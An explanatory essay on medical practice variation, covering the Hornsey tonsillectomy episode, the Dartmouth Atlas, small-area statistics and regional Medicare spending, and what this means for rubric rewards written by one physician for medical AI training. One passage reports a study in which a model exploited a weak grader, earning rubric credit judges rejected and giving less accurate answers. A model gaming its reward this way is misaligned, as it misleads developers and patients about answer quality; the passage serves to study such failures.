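# What research on medical practice variation shows about how far clinical standards diverge, and what it means for AI rewards written by one expert

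## Practice variation, unwarranted variation and rubric rewards

Doctors often treat similar patients differently, and researchers call these differences practice variation. One of the oldest and clearest examples comes from the English borough of Hornsey, where a single school health officer in the early twentieth century examined the schoolchildren and decided which of them should have their tonsils out. Within a year of a new officer taking over, the rate of tonsillectomy fell to about a tenth of what it had been, and it stayed low for years. *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions* (Wennberg, 2005) recounts that J. Alison Glover, the British physician who documented the episode in the 1930s, attributed the drop to a change in medical opinion. The new officer would very likely not have recommended surgery for a child whom the first officer sent to have it.

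That old finding now matters to people who build medical AI. Developers train models on open-ended health questions by rewarding answers that match a list of what a good answer should contain. If one doctor writes the list, the model learns that doctor's standard. If each Hornsey officer had written a list about sore throats, models trained on the two lists would have given many parents opposite advice, and both would have scored well in training.

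### When variation counts as unwarranted

*Determinants of Medical Practice Variation Among Primary Care Physicians*, a study protocol, distinguishes practice variation, which is a difference between doctors, from overuse and underuse, which are departures from a guideline or some other standard. The tenfold gap in Hornsey therefore does not show which officer was right, and both may have been wrong. It does suggest a difference in practice style, a doctor's stable tendency to treat similar patients more or less intensively than colleagues do.

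Some variation in medical practice is appropriate. Wennberg, Brownlee and colleagues (2008) at Dartmouth provide the usual test for the rest: variation is unwarranted when illness, medical evidence and patient preferences cannot explain it. Illness explains the rate of hip fracture surgery, for example. Doctors diagnose and operate on almost every broken hip, so the surgery rate follows the fracture rate, as Goodman and Goodman (2017) explain in *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation*. Now suppose surgeons in one town replace twice as many knees per thousand residents as surgeons in the next. The first town may have more arthritis, or more of the kind of patient for whom good trials support surgery. Its patients may also want surgery more, though this counts as a preference only if they know their options and the odds. If none of these differences explains the gap, it is unwarranted.

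### Effective, preference-sensitive and supply-sensitive care

John Wennberg launched the modern field with his studies of Vermont in the early 1970s and later founded the Dartmouth Atlas, which maps American treatment rates. He sorts care into three categories because the "right rate" means something different in each, so the same gap in rates between two towns also has a different meaning.

Effective care, such as aspirin for a heart attack, has a well-established benefit, so close to 100 percent of eligible patients should get it in every town, regardless of local values. In a town where only 70 percent get it, many patients are missing care they should have.

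Preference-sensitive care offers two or more reasonable options, and the right choice depends on what the patient values. A woman with early-stage breast cancer can usually have the whole breast removed (mastectomy) or only the tumor (lumpectomy). Trials found about the same survival either way. Lumpectomy keeps the breast but can mean radiation or chemotherapy and living with the risk that the cancer returns in the same place. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care* reports that in 1992–93, 48 percent of such women on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, had a lumpectomy in Elyria, Ohio, compared with fewer than 12 percent in nearby Columbus and about 1 percent in Rapid City, South Dakota. A reporter who went to Rapid City found that one surgeon performed virtually all the region's breast cancer operations, believed strongly in mastectomy and did not offer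 lumpectomy.

Here the right rate is whatever results when informed patients choose, so it can't be known in advance and may properly differ from town to town. The idea grew out of prostate surgery. In the early 1980s, urologists held rival theories about when to operate, and their patients mostly followed their advice. Later studies found that the operation made urination easier but caused incontinence and sexual problems far more often than doctors had realized. Men weigh these outcomes very differently, but Goodman and Goodman write that most decisions rested on the average value the urologist assigned to each one.

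Supply-sensitive care covers services such as visits, scans and hospital days, whose use rises with local capacity and for which there is little evidence on the right amount. For example, an emergency room doctor whose heart-failure patient is getting worse can either admit the patient or step up the drugs and monitor the patient at home. Goodman and Goodman note that clinicians often disagree about such a patient even when they know the guidelines, and that the number of beds in the area influences the threshold for admission without anyone noticing. In the early 1960s, the public health researcher Milton Roemer observed that hospitals fill the beds they build. Wennberg searched a *British Medical Journal* handbook of clinical evidence and found no guidance on when to hospitalize someone with heart failure.

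The right rate of supply-sensitive care would be the point beyond which additional visits and days in hospital no longer help patients. Finding that point requires studies of patient outcomes, and few existed in 2005.

The categories overlap. Hospital admission is plainly effective care for a heart-failure patient in shock, while for a frail patient the decision may depend on firm views about dying at home. But when two doctors disagree, a reader can still use the categories to ask whether one of them missed something, whether either of them asked the patient, or whether nobody knows which doctor is right.

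### The dispute over "unwarranted"

One weakness of the definition is that it works by elimination. Researchers adjust for the explanations in their data and call the remaining variation unwarranted, but that remainder also includes variation due to chance and to good reasons missing from the data.

Groenewoud, Westert and Boer (2023) make this complaint about Wennberg's method in *Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks*, and their own research shows how the unexplained remainder depends on which variables researchers measure. Euthanasia's share of deaths was more than 25 times as high in the Dutch municipalities with the highest rates as in those with the lowest. After they adjusted for age, church attendance, politics, income, self-rated health and the supply of volunteers, a sevenfold gap remained. A team without data on church attendance would presumably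 have found a bigger gap. The sevenfold gap could be unwarranted variation or the effect of variables they did not measure.

Few researchers who call practice variation "unwarranted" have explained how they decide what qualifies. *Theory and Measurement in the Study of Medical Practice Variation* (Mercuri, 2013) includes a review, written with the health economist Amiram Gafni, of 46 articles that applied the word to medical practice. Thirty-two offered no framework for deciding what is unwarranted, and 18 of those did not cite someone else's. The review found only one study that measured what patients wanted, and it covered their inclination to seek care, not their choice among treatments. The problem persists. A German study, *Regional variation in access to and quality of acute stroke care*, acknowledges that its routine data contain no patient preferences and lack some clinical details.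 According to *From data to practice change*, published atlases of treatment rates mostly leave readers to judge whether a gap is too wide for need to explain. NIHCR (2015), an American policy institute, concluded that better data and methods had shown unwarranted geographic variation to be less extensive than previously believed.

The Dartmouth researchers have several replies. One, from Wennberg, is that there is no epidemiological evidence that illness or informed preferences change as sharply as surgery rates do at the borders between hospital markets. It would be strange if 48 percent of women in Elyria wanted a lumpectomy and only 1 percent in Rapid City did.

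Another reply is to compare only patients who died, which holds illness roughly constant. In the Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Supply-sensitive care*, patients in the lowest-use region spent about six days in the hospital during their last six months, and patients in the highest-use region spent about twenty. The argument is that because all these patients died, hidden differences in sickness can hardly explain the gap. This is decent evidence about illness, though it leaves out patients whom treatment saved. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because people in different places may want different care at the end of life.

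The most persuasive reply to critics who say nobody measures what informed patients want comes from two prepaid group practices, in Denver and Seattle. In the early 1990s, they gave men with enlarged prostates a decision aid that explained the benefits and harms of surgery and of watchful waiting. Prostatectomy rates fell by 40 percent, while rates at a comparison site in Tacoma that did not use the aid did not change. So at least in those clinics, the earlier rate had not reflected what informed men wanted. This evidence covers one operation in two organizations, so it can't be generalized to all of medicine.

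The Dartmouth group seems right that unwarranted variation exists, since some variation remains after accounting for every legitimate explanation anyone has tested. But the critics seem right about its size, because the figure a study reports as unwarranted is usually closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. Cases like Hornsey, where the doctor changes but the patient population stays the same, are valuable because they mostly avoid this problem.

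### How a rubric becomes a reward

A computer can't check answers to most health questions the way it can check answers to math problems, because a health answer may be partly right, incomplete, or fine except for one dangerous detail. *ConRub-Med* (2026) gives this as the reason for using rubrics. A rubric is a list of checkable statements, called criteria, each with points for meeting it or a penalty for violating it. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, describe the usual procedure, in which a second language model decides yes or no on each criterion separately and a program adds up the points.

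Suppose a man with heart failure writes that his ankles have swollen and he has been more breathless for three days. One doctor writes three criteria for grading the reply, and the model in training produces three answers. Answer A is to go to the hospital that day. Answer B is to phone his clinic that day for a change of dose and close monitoring. Answer C is to double his water pills himself.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
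|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises going to the hospital the same day | +5 | yes | no | no |
| Lists warning signs that call for an ambulance | +3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Tells him to double his pills without contacting a clinician | −4 | no | no | yes |
| Points earned | | 8 | 3 | −1 |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.375 | −0.125 |

The rubric reward is the points earned divided by the positive points available, here 5 + 3 = 8. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, which also gives credit for each penalty avoided and divides by the total of all the points, ignoring minus signs. The three answers would then score 1.00, 0.58 and 0.25. The order is the same, and for any one question each formula is a linear rescaling of the other.

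Training then uses the score to change the model, commonly through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) describes for health questions. The model writes several answers to one question. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation. For A, B and C, the results are about +1.27, −0.09 and −1.18. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with positive numbers more likely and answers with negative numbers less likely, in proportion to the size of the number. A separate penalty keeps the model from moving too far from a reference version of itself.

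Because the method only compares answers within a group, adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. For the same reason, the choice between the two formulas has no effect. If every answer earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question, and *ConRub-Med* uses a second judge in that situation.

The effect of who wrote the first criterion does not average out. Answer B is defensible medicine, but the training still pushed the model slightly away from it. A doctor who prefers to manage such patients at home would have given the five points to phoning the clinic. A and B would then have swapped scores, and the model would have learned to keep the man out of the hospital.

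Training of this kind does change models, and it can change them in unintended ways. Ahmadi and colleagues raised a fairly small open model's accuracy on heart-related questions from 36 to 50 percent, judged against criteria written by physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with a weaker judge and checked the criteria it was newly credited with meeting. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39 percent of those credits early in training and 65 percent by the end. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Even then, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A better judge applies the rubric more faithfully, but it can't add criteria that the rubric's writer left out.

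### One question or a whole dataset

An expert can write criteria for a single question or general criteria that apply to thousands. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did both in *ClinAlign*, with a panel of 111 physicians. For 7,034 questions, a language model drafted the criteria, one physician revised them and another had to agree. This took 632 hours, or a little over five minutes per question. The team and its physicians then condensed the results into 119 general principles, which a language model used to write criteria for 16,872 more questions. Yang and colleagues went further and condensed a large body of physician-written criteria into 29 shared ones, with a model picking those that fit each question.

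Both projects drew on many doctors. The same methods would work just as well with one, but the consequences would depend on how many questions that doctor's criteria applied to. If a hundred doctors each write criteria for their own questions, preferences for hospital care and home care will partly offset each other across the dataset, even though each question reflects one view. If one doctor writes the principle that patients with worsening heart failure should go to the hospital the same day, that principle applies to every heart-failure question, and adding more questions only repeats it. Another doctor might well have written a different principle. When three physicians each compared the same pairs of answers for Lyu and colleagues, they were unanimous on just 55 percent.

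### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Experts can differ in several ways, which call for different remedies. Suppose two cardiologists each review the same hundred heart-failure patients and decide whom to admit. If one admits sixty and the other thirty, they show level noise, a stable difference between judges in overall strictness or intensity. In a clinic, this appears as practice style. If both admit forty-five but choose different patients, because one worries about those who live alone and the other about those with failing kidneys, they show pattern noise, a difference in how particular judges respond to particular cases, beyond their overall strictness. If the first cardiologist reviewed the same charts a month later with the names changed, some decisions would probably change. This is occasion noise, the differences between one judge's verdicts on the same case at different times.

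If the components are independent of each other, their variances add:

total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

"Noise" here means that the two cardiologists disagree, not that either is mistaken. A supply-sensitive decision like this one may have no established answer.

Each component of noise takes different data to measure. Level noise can be measured when several doctors each judge many comparable cases. For pattern noise, the doctors need to judge the same cases, and each doctor needs to judge them more than once, because otherwise pattern noise can't be separated from occasion noise. Similarly, if one doctor writes a rubric in an afternoon and writes it again a month later without looking at the first version, comparing the two would expose some of the occasion noise. The doctor's level and pattern would be the same in both versions, so only a second doctor's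 rubric could reveal them.

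## Maps of treatment rates by region

Most of the early evidence for practice variation came from maps. In small-area analysis, a researcher divides a state or country into areas, counts how many residents of each had a particular operation in a year, and compares the rates. The method uses records that hospitals and insurers already keep, so it can cover millions of people, but those records contain little about why any particular patient had the operation.

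### How small-area analysis works

Researchers usually draw the areas by grouping towns or postal codes according to the hospital most of their residents use. Each operation counts toward the area where the patient lives, wherever it was performed. Otherwise, a city with a large teaching hospital would seem to have a very high surgery rate just because people travel there for surgery.

Areas also differ in age and sex, so the next step is to work out how many operations each area would have if its residents had surgery at the same rate as people of their age and sex in the whole region. Ibáñez, Librero and colleagues (2009), in *Is there much variation in variation?*, did this for 147 Spanish health areas with eight age groups for each sex:

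expected operations = sum over all groups of (residents in the group × region-wide rate for the group)

Suppose that across a region, surgeons replace 0.5 knees a year per 1,000 people under 65 and 6 per 1,000 people aged 65 and over. Two towns, each with 10,000 people, had 21 knee replacements apiece last year.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents under 65 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Residents 65 and over | 1,000 | 4,000 |
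| Expected operations | 4.5 + 6 = 10.5 | 3 + 24 = 27 |
| Observed operations | 21 | 21 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 2.0 | 0.78 |

The two towns have the same crude rate, but Town A had twice as many operations as its age mix predicts, and Town B had about a fifth fewer. If Town A has many retired roofers with worn-out knees, however, its ratio of actual to predicted operations will still be 2.0, and its surgeons will seem more eager to operate than they are.

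### From Glover to the Dartmouth Atlas

Glover's 1938 paper, the source of the Hornsey story, also compared tonsillectomy rates across districts in England. *Tonsillectomy and circumcision* recounts Glover's finding that the number of children at public elementary schools who had their tonsils out rose from 42,000 in 1919 to 84,000 in 1937. *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* (van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2020), which reviews this literature, gives Glover's average rates for 1932–36, the highest of which was nearly 13 times the lowest. In a 1948 follow-up, Glover reported that surgeons had operated on 5.0 percent of schoolchildren in one area and 0.1 percent in another.

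Few people followed this up for three decades. McPherson (2007) describes how studies of unexplained differences in surgery multiplied in the late 1960s and early 1970s, around the time the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane was arguing that much of modern medicine lacked good evidence that it worked.

The most influential of these studies came from Vermont, where Wennberg was running a federal program meant to spread medical advances to every community. Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn divided the state into 13 hospital service areas and combined hospital discharge records, surveys of hospitals and Medicare claims. Bronner and Goodman (2022) write in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* that the researchers expected to find people going without care. Instead, they found large differences between neighboring areas in surgery, hospital and nursing home admissions, and spending per person.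 Areas with more doctors providing a service tended to use more of it.

One comparison involved Wennberg's own neighborhood. According to *Braveheart*, a magazine profile by Mahar, his family lived about a hundred yards from the boundary between the Waterbury and Stowe school systems. By age 15, 70 percent of children in Stowe had had their tonsils removed, compared with 20 percent in Waterbury. Even with only a hundred children in each town, chance would rarely move either figure by more than ten percentage points.

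The medical journals rejected the paper with form letters, according to Mahar, and *Science* published it in 1973 as *Small area variations in health care delivery*. Its abstract interprets the differences in use as a sign of considerable uncertainty about how well different kinds and amounts of care work. Wennberg later calculated from Maine data that tonsillectomies would cost the United States less than $200 million a year if the whole country had the rate of the low-use communities, and nearly $1 billion if it had the rate of the high-use communities, in 1975 dollars.

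The Dartmouth Atlas, first published in 1996, applied the Vermont method to the entire country. Bronner and Goodman, who both worked on it, explain that the team assigned each postal code to the hospital area where most of its Medicare patients went, which produced 3,436 hospital service areas. The team then grouped these into 306 hospital referral regions, each with at least 120,000 people, by where patients went for major heart surgery and neurosurgery. The larger regions matter because patients in cities often cross the boundaries of the smaller areas, and an area's rate means little if much of the care it counts took place elsewhere.

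The Dartmouth Atlas used Medicare data because no comparable database covered younger Americans, so its best-known figures describe people aged 65 and over. An Atlas report on the early 2000s found four- to tenfold differences between referral regions in rates of hip, knee and shoulder replacement. According to Bronner and Goodman, later work with private insurance and Medicaid claims found that variation is, if anything, larger among younger patients.

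The differences also persist. The Atlas team found that the supply of hospitals and doctors varied about as widely in 2006 as in 1996, and generally in the same places. A 2021 update covering 2011 to 2018 still found wide regional differences in spending, readmissions and quality of care.

### Measuring the spread and allowing for chance

Researchers mostly use three measures. The simplest is the highest-to-lowest ratio, also known as the extremal quotient:

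highest area rate ÷ lowest area rate

The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest is easy to understand, but it is also easy to misuse because it ignores every area but two. It can also become very large when the lowest rate is close to zero. Glover's rates of 5.0 and 0.1 percent give a ratio of 50, but if 0.1 is a rounded figure, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 33 to 100. Some researchers therefore drop the extremes. *Measuring the level of compulsory hospitalisation in mental health care*, for instance, also divides the rate at the 90th percentile by the rate at the 10th.

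The coefficient of variation uses all the areas:

standard deviation of the area rates ÷ mean of the area rates

Neither measure separates real differences from luck, and luck can do a lot. Imagine 20 areas whose residents are equally sick and whose doctors all think alike, so that each area expects 25 operations a year. The actual counts will still differ, because a few more or a few fewer people happen to need surgery in any given year. For fairly rare, independent events like these, the variance of the count is about equal to its average (the Poisson distribution), so the standard deviation is √25 = 5. Among 20 such areas, the busiest will typically be about 1.87 standard deviations above average and the quietest about as far below:

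highest: 25 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 34.3
lowest: 25 − 1.87 × 5 ≈ 15.7
ratio: 34.3 ÷ 15.7 ≈ 2.2

A newspaper could truthfully report that surgery is more than twice as common in some areas as in others, even though the difference was due to chance alone. With 200 areas of the same size, the typical ratio of the highest rate to the lowest rises to about 3, because chance produces more extreme rates when there are more areas. If each of the 20 areas had 400 expected operations, the ratio would fall to about 1.2.

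The systematic component of variation (SCV), which McPherson and colleagues introduced in 1982, subtracts the part that chance should produce. With O for the observed operations in an area, E for the expected operations and N for the number of areas:

SCV = (100 ÷ N) × [sum of (O − E)² ÷ E² − sum of 1 ÷ E]

The first sum measures how far the areas depart from expectation, and the second how far they would depart by chance alone. In the imaginary example, each sum comes to about 0.04 per area, so the SCV is about zero, even though the coefficient of variation is 20 percent, which looks substantial. If half the areas really operate 20 percent more than average and the other half 20 percent less, the first sum grows to about 0.08 per area and the SCV to about 4. The square root of SCV ÷ 100 gives the typical size of the real departures from average, here 20 percent.

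The subtraction assumes that events are independent. Tonsil operations roughly satisfy this, because a child can have only one. Hospital stays often don't, since one very sick patient may have five in a year. Ibáñez and colleagues note that, in simulations, the spread due to chance can be surprisingly large when readmissions are frequent or the procedure is uncommon.

### Operations that vary little and operations that vary a lot

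Ibáñez and colleagues computed all these measures for Spain in 2002. Three of their procedures have fairly similar overall rates, which makes for a reasonable comparison:

| | Hip fracture admission | Appendectomy | Knee replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per 10,000 residents | 10.6 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Highest ÷ lowest rate | 4.1 | 20.6 | 29.1 |
| Same ratio without the top and bottom 5% of areas | 2.4 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
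| Coefficient of variation | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| SCV | 7 | 11 | 25 |

By the plain ratio, appendectomy rates appear to vary almost as much as knee replacement rates, but with the extreme areas excluded, they vary almost as little as hip fracture rates. A few unusual areas or records accounted for most of the apparent variation.

Knee replacement rates vary more between areas than hip fracture rates on every measure. By the square-root rule, the typical area differs from its expected number of hip fractures by about 26 percent and of knee replacements by about 50 percent. An average area had some 230 hip fracture admissions and 158 knee replacements, so chance alone would account for differences of only 7 or 8 percent.

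Back surgery rates follow a similar pattern to knee surgery rates. Bronner and Goodman list back surgery among the operations whose rates vary widely for reasons that patients' characteristics could not explain, along with hip replacement, hysterectomy and surgery to clear the neck arteries. A surgeon has little to decide when an X-ray shows a broken hip, but when someone with back pain has a worn disc, the surgeon has to judge whether the disc is causing the pain, whether the pain will get better without surgery, and how much pain justifies an operation.

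Wennberg concluded that the amount of variation in treatment rates shows how much doctors disagree. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Modus Operandi* (1984) presented this view to a general audience, saying that the range of rates reflected the profession's uncertainty about how to diagnose and treat common conditions.

The best support for this among the maps is *Small-Area Variations in the Use of Common Surgical Procedures* (McPherson, Wennberg and colleagues, 1982), which compared seven operations across 18 areas of New England, 21 districts of the English West Midlands and seven areas of southern Norway. New England had more surgery overall, but in all three countries, tonsillectomy, hysterectomy, prostatectomy and hemorrhoid surgery varied more from area to area than appendectomy, hernia repair and gallbladder removal did. The countries paid for medical care in very different ways, so American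 insurance is unlikely to explain the pattern. The amount of variation seems to depend more on the operation, as it would if surgeons in all three countries were unsure about the same things.

The ranking can change with place and time. Hernia repair was one of the less variable operations in 1982, but twenty years later in Spain it had an SCV of 17, well above appendectomy.

The SCV removes variation due to chance, but it still includes variation due to differences in illness. Researchers interpret it with rough cut-offs, which differ between studies. *Geographic variation in the utilisation of specialist healthcare*, a Norwegian study, cites the suggestion that values above 3 probably reflect differences in medical practice, while *Practice variation in surgical treatment for lumbar degenerative disc disease*, from the Netherlands, counts anything below 5 as low. Hip fracture admissions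 in Spain had an SCV of 7, which is notable variation by either cut-off. But hip fractures nearly always lead to hospital admission, so a likelier explanation is that old people break their hips more often in some places than in others. Comparing two procedures across the same areas is therefore more informative than comparing one procedure with a fixed threshold, though even then the procedures may differ because arthritis is more unevenly distributed than fractures.

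### Medicare spending before and after price adjustment

Medicare spends roughly twice as much per person in its most expensive hospital referral regions as in its cheapest. This figure made the Atlas famous in Washington, but unlike counts of operations, it needs to be adjusted for price. Medicare pays more where local costs are high, and it pays extra to hospitals that train new doctors or treat many low-income patients.

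The Dartmouth Atlas published a spending series in 2011 that adjusts for all of these. It calculates what Medicare would have spent in each region if it paid the same price for the same service everywhere. Suppose one region spends $14,000 per person at prices 15 percent above the national average, and another spends $7,000 at prices 10 percent below it. At average prices, the first would spend about $12,200 and the second about $7,800, so the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.6. In this example, prices explain a good part of the gap, and the rest is a difference in how much care people get.

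A substantial gap also remains in the real data. Gottlieb and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of their 2010 paper, *Prices Don't Drive Regional Medicare Spending Variations*. But adjusting for prices matters for individual regions, because it can make spending in an expensive city with many teaching hospitals look much closer to typical.

The range from six to twenty hospital days in the last six months of life also doesn't include price differences, because it counts days rather than spending. Bronner and Goodman also describe a comparison of 48 hospitals in the Los Angeles region, where Medicare's spending on chronically ill patients in their last two years of life varied more than twofold. Hospitals in one region face similar wages and rents, so local costs can't explain much of this variation, although the extra payments for teaching and for low-income patients might explain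 some.

In the 1980s, Wennberg found that doctors in Boston used about twice as many resources on their patients as doctors in New Haven, though both cities have famous university hospitals. Most of Boston's extra beds held patients with medical conditions for which admission is often a judgment call. Determining whether Boston's patients benefited from the extra care requires data on outcomes.

### Atlases in other countries

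Researchers have found similar variation in other countries, including those with national health systems. Wennberg (2011), in *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice*, described the first *NHS Atlas of Variation in Healthcare* as showing a pattern in England similar to the American one. Bevan, in *Curious incidence and evidence based policy making*, cites a thirtyfold range across England in 2007–10 in the rate at which surgeons inserted grommets, tiny tubes that drain fluid through children's eardrums. Spain built an atlas on the Dartmouth model, and Dartmouth researchers used Norwegian data to study newborn care. The Wennberg International Collaborative, a forum that Goodman and Gwyn Bevan convened in 2010, now draws researchers from every continent.

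Tonsillectomy in children has the longest international record. The figures below come from the review by van Munster and colleagues.

| Place and period | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manitoba, Canada, 1972–74 | 11.1 per 1,000 | 148.7 per 1,000 | 13.4 |
| Scotland, 1990 | 3.6 per 1,000 | 8.0 per 1,000 | 2.2 |
| Italy, study from 2009 | 2.9 per 1,000 | 12.5 per 1,000 | 4.3 |
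| England, atlas from 2012 | 0.8 per 1,000 | 5.0 per 1,000 | 6.0 |

These ratios should not be ranked against each other, because the studies cover different ages and use areas of different sizes. *Considering the full care pathway in regional variation in paediatric otitis media* points out, when comparing Dutch with Canadian results, that smaller areas tend to differ more. Scotland's ratio of 2.2 equals the one that chance produced in the example with 25 expected operations, so interpreting it requires knowing how many operations each rate is based on. In England, leaving out the highest and lowest rates cuts the range from sixfold to 2.9-fold. France appeared to vary less than England or the United States in 2008–10, but its SCV was still 7.6.

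Van Munster and colleagues examined whether better evidence had narrowed differences in rates of tonsil surgery. In 1984, a trial established specific criteria for operating on children with severe tonsillitis, such as at least seven episodes in the past year, and these were accepted internationally. Two later trials found no major benefit in milder cases, and guidelines became stricter. The team expected variation to shrink, but across 21 studies from 12 countries they found no evidence that the new criteria had reduced it, although the only differences greater than tenfold were in the earliest publications.

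This is a weak test, because only seven of the studies adjusted for age and sex, and their methods varied too much to reveal a modest improvement. Still, the sixfold range in England nearly thirty years later would be surprising if written criteria had made most doctors' decisions consistent. Doctors who accept the same threshold can still count sore throats differently, make exceptions for different children, or operate for another reason, such as disturbed sleep.

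### What a rate cannot show

A map of treatment rates doesn't show which area's rate is right. Wennberg and Gittelsohn acknowledged this in 1973. Children in Waterbury may have been going without a useful operation, or children in Stowe may have been having a useless one, and nobody had the controlled comparisons needed to decide. Tran, Liew and colleagues make the same point about the Australian state of Victoria in *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* (2021). Except in effective care, a rate is no more likely to be correct because it is the highest, the lowest or the average.

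Similar treatment rates across regions would not show that the treatment was needed. Mahar reports Wennberg's estimate that half of American children had their tonsils out in the 1930s and 1940s. If every town had removed the tonsils of exactly half its children, a map would have shown no variation, but a great many children would still have had an operation they did not need.

High treatment rates are compatible with greed, sincere belief in the operation, spare beds, or patients who ask for it, so the maps can't be used to establish motives. Some early readers inferred motives anyway. In 1977 Francis Moore, a prominent Harvard surgeon, complained that people in congressional hearings were using Wennberg's articles to prove that surgeons operate on a whim or for money. Wennberg and Gittelsohn replied that they had never written anything of the kind.

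Most importantly for anyone choosing an expert to write criteria, an area's rate is an average over all of its doctors. Suppose ten surgeons in one town each operate on 30 of every 100 patients with a certain kind of back pain. In the next town, five surgeons operate on 10 of every 100 and the other five on 50. If the surgeons are equally busy, both towns have a rate of 30 percent, and the map shows no variation. Yet a patient in the second town is five times as likely to have surgery with one surgeon as with another. In general, when doctors see equal numbers of similar patients:

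variance among all doctors = variance between area averages + average variance within areas

A map of treatment rates measures only differences in practice between regions, and does so imperfectly because differences between patients also affect the rates. Differences between doctors within a region could be small, if doctors who work together come to think alike, or much larger than those between regions. Even two surgeons with identical rates may be choosing different patients, a form of variation called pattern noise that rates don't show. The maps therefore suggest that a back surgeon from a high-rate region and one from a low-rate region would probably write different criteria for the same patient, but they don't show how much the criteria would differ if both surgeons worked in the same hospital.

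## Whether regions that do more get better results

Wennberg's comparison of Boston with New Haven did not show whether Boston's extra care helped anyone. New Haven's doctors may have been losing patients whom Boston's would have saved, or Boston may have been wasting money and exposing people to the risks of treatment for no benefit. To find out which, researchers had to learn what happened to the patients.

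Comparing people who received a lot of care with people who received little would make treatment look deadly, because sicker people get more treatment and are also more likely to die. Comparing regions has the same problem if one region's residents are sicker than another's.

### The 2003 study of outcomes

Fisher and colleagues (2003), in *The Implications of Regional Variations in Medicare Spending. Part 2*, studied four groups of Medicare patients. Three groups had entered the hospital between 1993 and 1995 with a broken hip, colorectal cancer or a heart attack. Nearly everyone with a broken hip or a heart attack goes to the hospital, so a region that admits people more readily doesn't add healthier patients to those two groups. The fourth group came from a national survey of people on Medicare.

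The team measured each region's intensity of care by Medicare's spending there on people near the end of life, which was meant to compare people who were about equally ill. It then assigned each patient the intensity of their home region, regardless of what their own care had cost.

Patients in the high-spending regions were about as healthy at the start as patients elsewhere but received about 60 percent more care. The table gives the relative risk of dying within five years for each 10 percent increase in a region's end-of-life spending. A figure below 1 would mean patients in higher-spending regions died less often.

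| Group | Patients | Relative risk of death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | 614,503 | 1.003 | 0.999 to 1.006 |
| Colorectal cancer | 195,429 | 1.012 | 1.004 to 1.019 |
| Heart attack | 159,393 | 1.007 | 1.001 to 1.014 |
| Survey sample | 18,190 | 1.01 | 0.99 to 1.03 |

For colorectal cancer, a 50 percent risk of death would become 50.6 percent in a region that spent 10 percent more. In a region that spent 60 percent more, the risk would be about 6 percent higher in relative terms. A small amount of unmeasured illness could produce that difference, so it is poor evidence that the extra care did harm. The absence of any benefit is more striking, because the interval for hip fractures goes no lower than 0.999. If the patients were comparable, 10 percent more spending reduced deaths by at most 0.1 percent.

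Patients in intensive regions also lost physical abilities at the same rate as other patients, and they were not consistently more satisfied. A companion paper found neither better quality of care nor better access to it. *Reflections on Geographic Variations in U.S. Health Care* (Skinner and Fisher, 2010), a reply to critics of the Dartmouth work, reports that the extra money went largely to hospital stays, physician visits, specialist consultations and tests, most of which is supply-sensitive care. It adds that the results stayed the same when the team measured regional intensity in other ways, such as by one year's spending on hip fracture patients.

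### Where the 30 percent figure came from

If extra spending does not improve health, it is tempting to add it all up and call it waste. Skinner and Fisher trace the best-known total to a 1997 paper that used Minneapolis as a model of efficiency. After adjustment for prices and illness, Medicare spent $3,722 per person there, against a national average of $4,878. The difference comes to $1,156, and the percentage depends on what one divides it by:

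1,156 ÷ 3,722 = 31 percent more than Minneapolis
1,156 ÷ 4,878 = 24 percent of actual spending

Only the second figure is the share of its spending that Medicare would save if every region spent like Minneapolis. In *Geography and the Debate Over Medicare Reform*, Wennberg, Fisher and Skinner later used low-cost regions as the benchmark and did estimate waste at 29 percent of Medicare spending. Other estimates were as low as 20 percent.

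The number was then applied beyond Medicare. In 2009 Peter Orszag, President Obama's budget director, cited economists who believed the country could cut health costs by 30 percent, or about $700 billion a year, without lowering quality. That assumes care for younger, privately insured patients contains as much excess as care for the old.

Skinner and Fisher think the 30 percent estimate of waste may be too low, because doctors in low-spending regions also perform operations that informed patients would refuse. They point out that three other groups reached similar totals. But one of those groups, the consulting firm McKinsey, defined waste differently, by comparing the United States with other rich countries, so the agreement is weaker support than it appears.

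All the regional estimates depend on the assumptions that the gap in spending reflects how doctors practice rather than how sick their patients are, and that expensive regions could safely drop the extra care. The 2003 study does not establish the second assumption. Some of the extra services may have saved lives while others caused harm, so that the average effect was zero. A region that cut both kinds would lose the beneficial ones. Fisher and colleagues urged caution about reducing spending.

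### Illness and poverty

Critics mostly disputed the first assumption. Richard Cooper, the most persistent of them, argued that spending is higher in some regions because more of their residents are poor.

Skinner and Fisher answered with survey data on 15,000 people. The highest-spending fifth of regions spent about $3,300 more per person than the lowest-spending fifth. Based on what Medicare spends on people at each income level, differences in income predicted only $343 of that gap, or about 10 percent. In their summary, they call it at most 4 percent of the variation, but 4 percent is its share of average spending. Differences in health, including diabetes, obesity and smoking, accounted for about another $600, which leaves over 70 percent of the gap unexplained.

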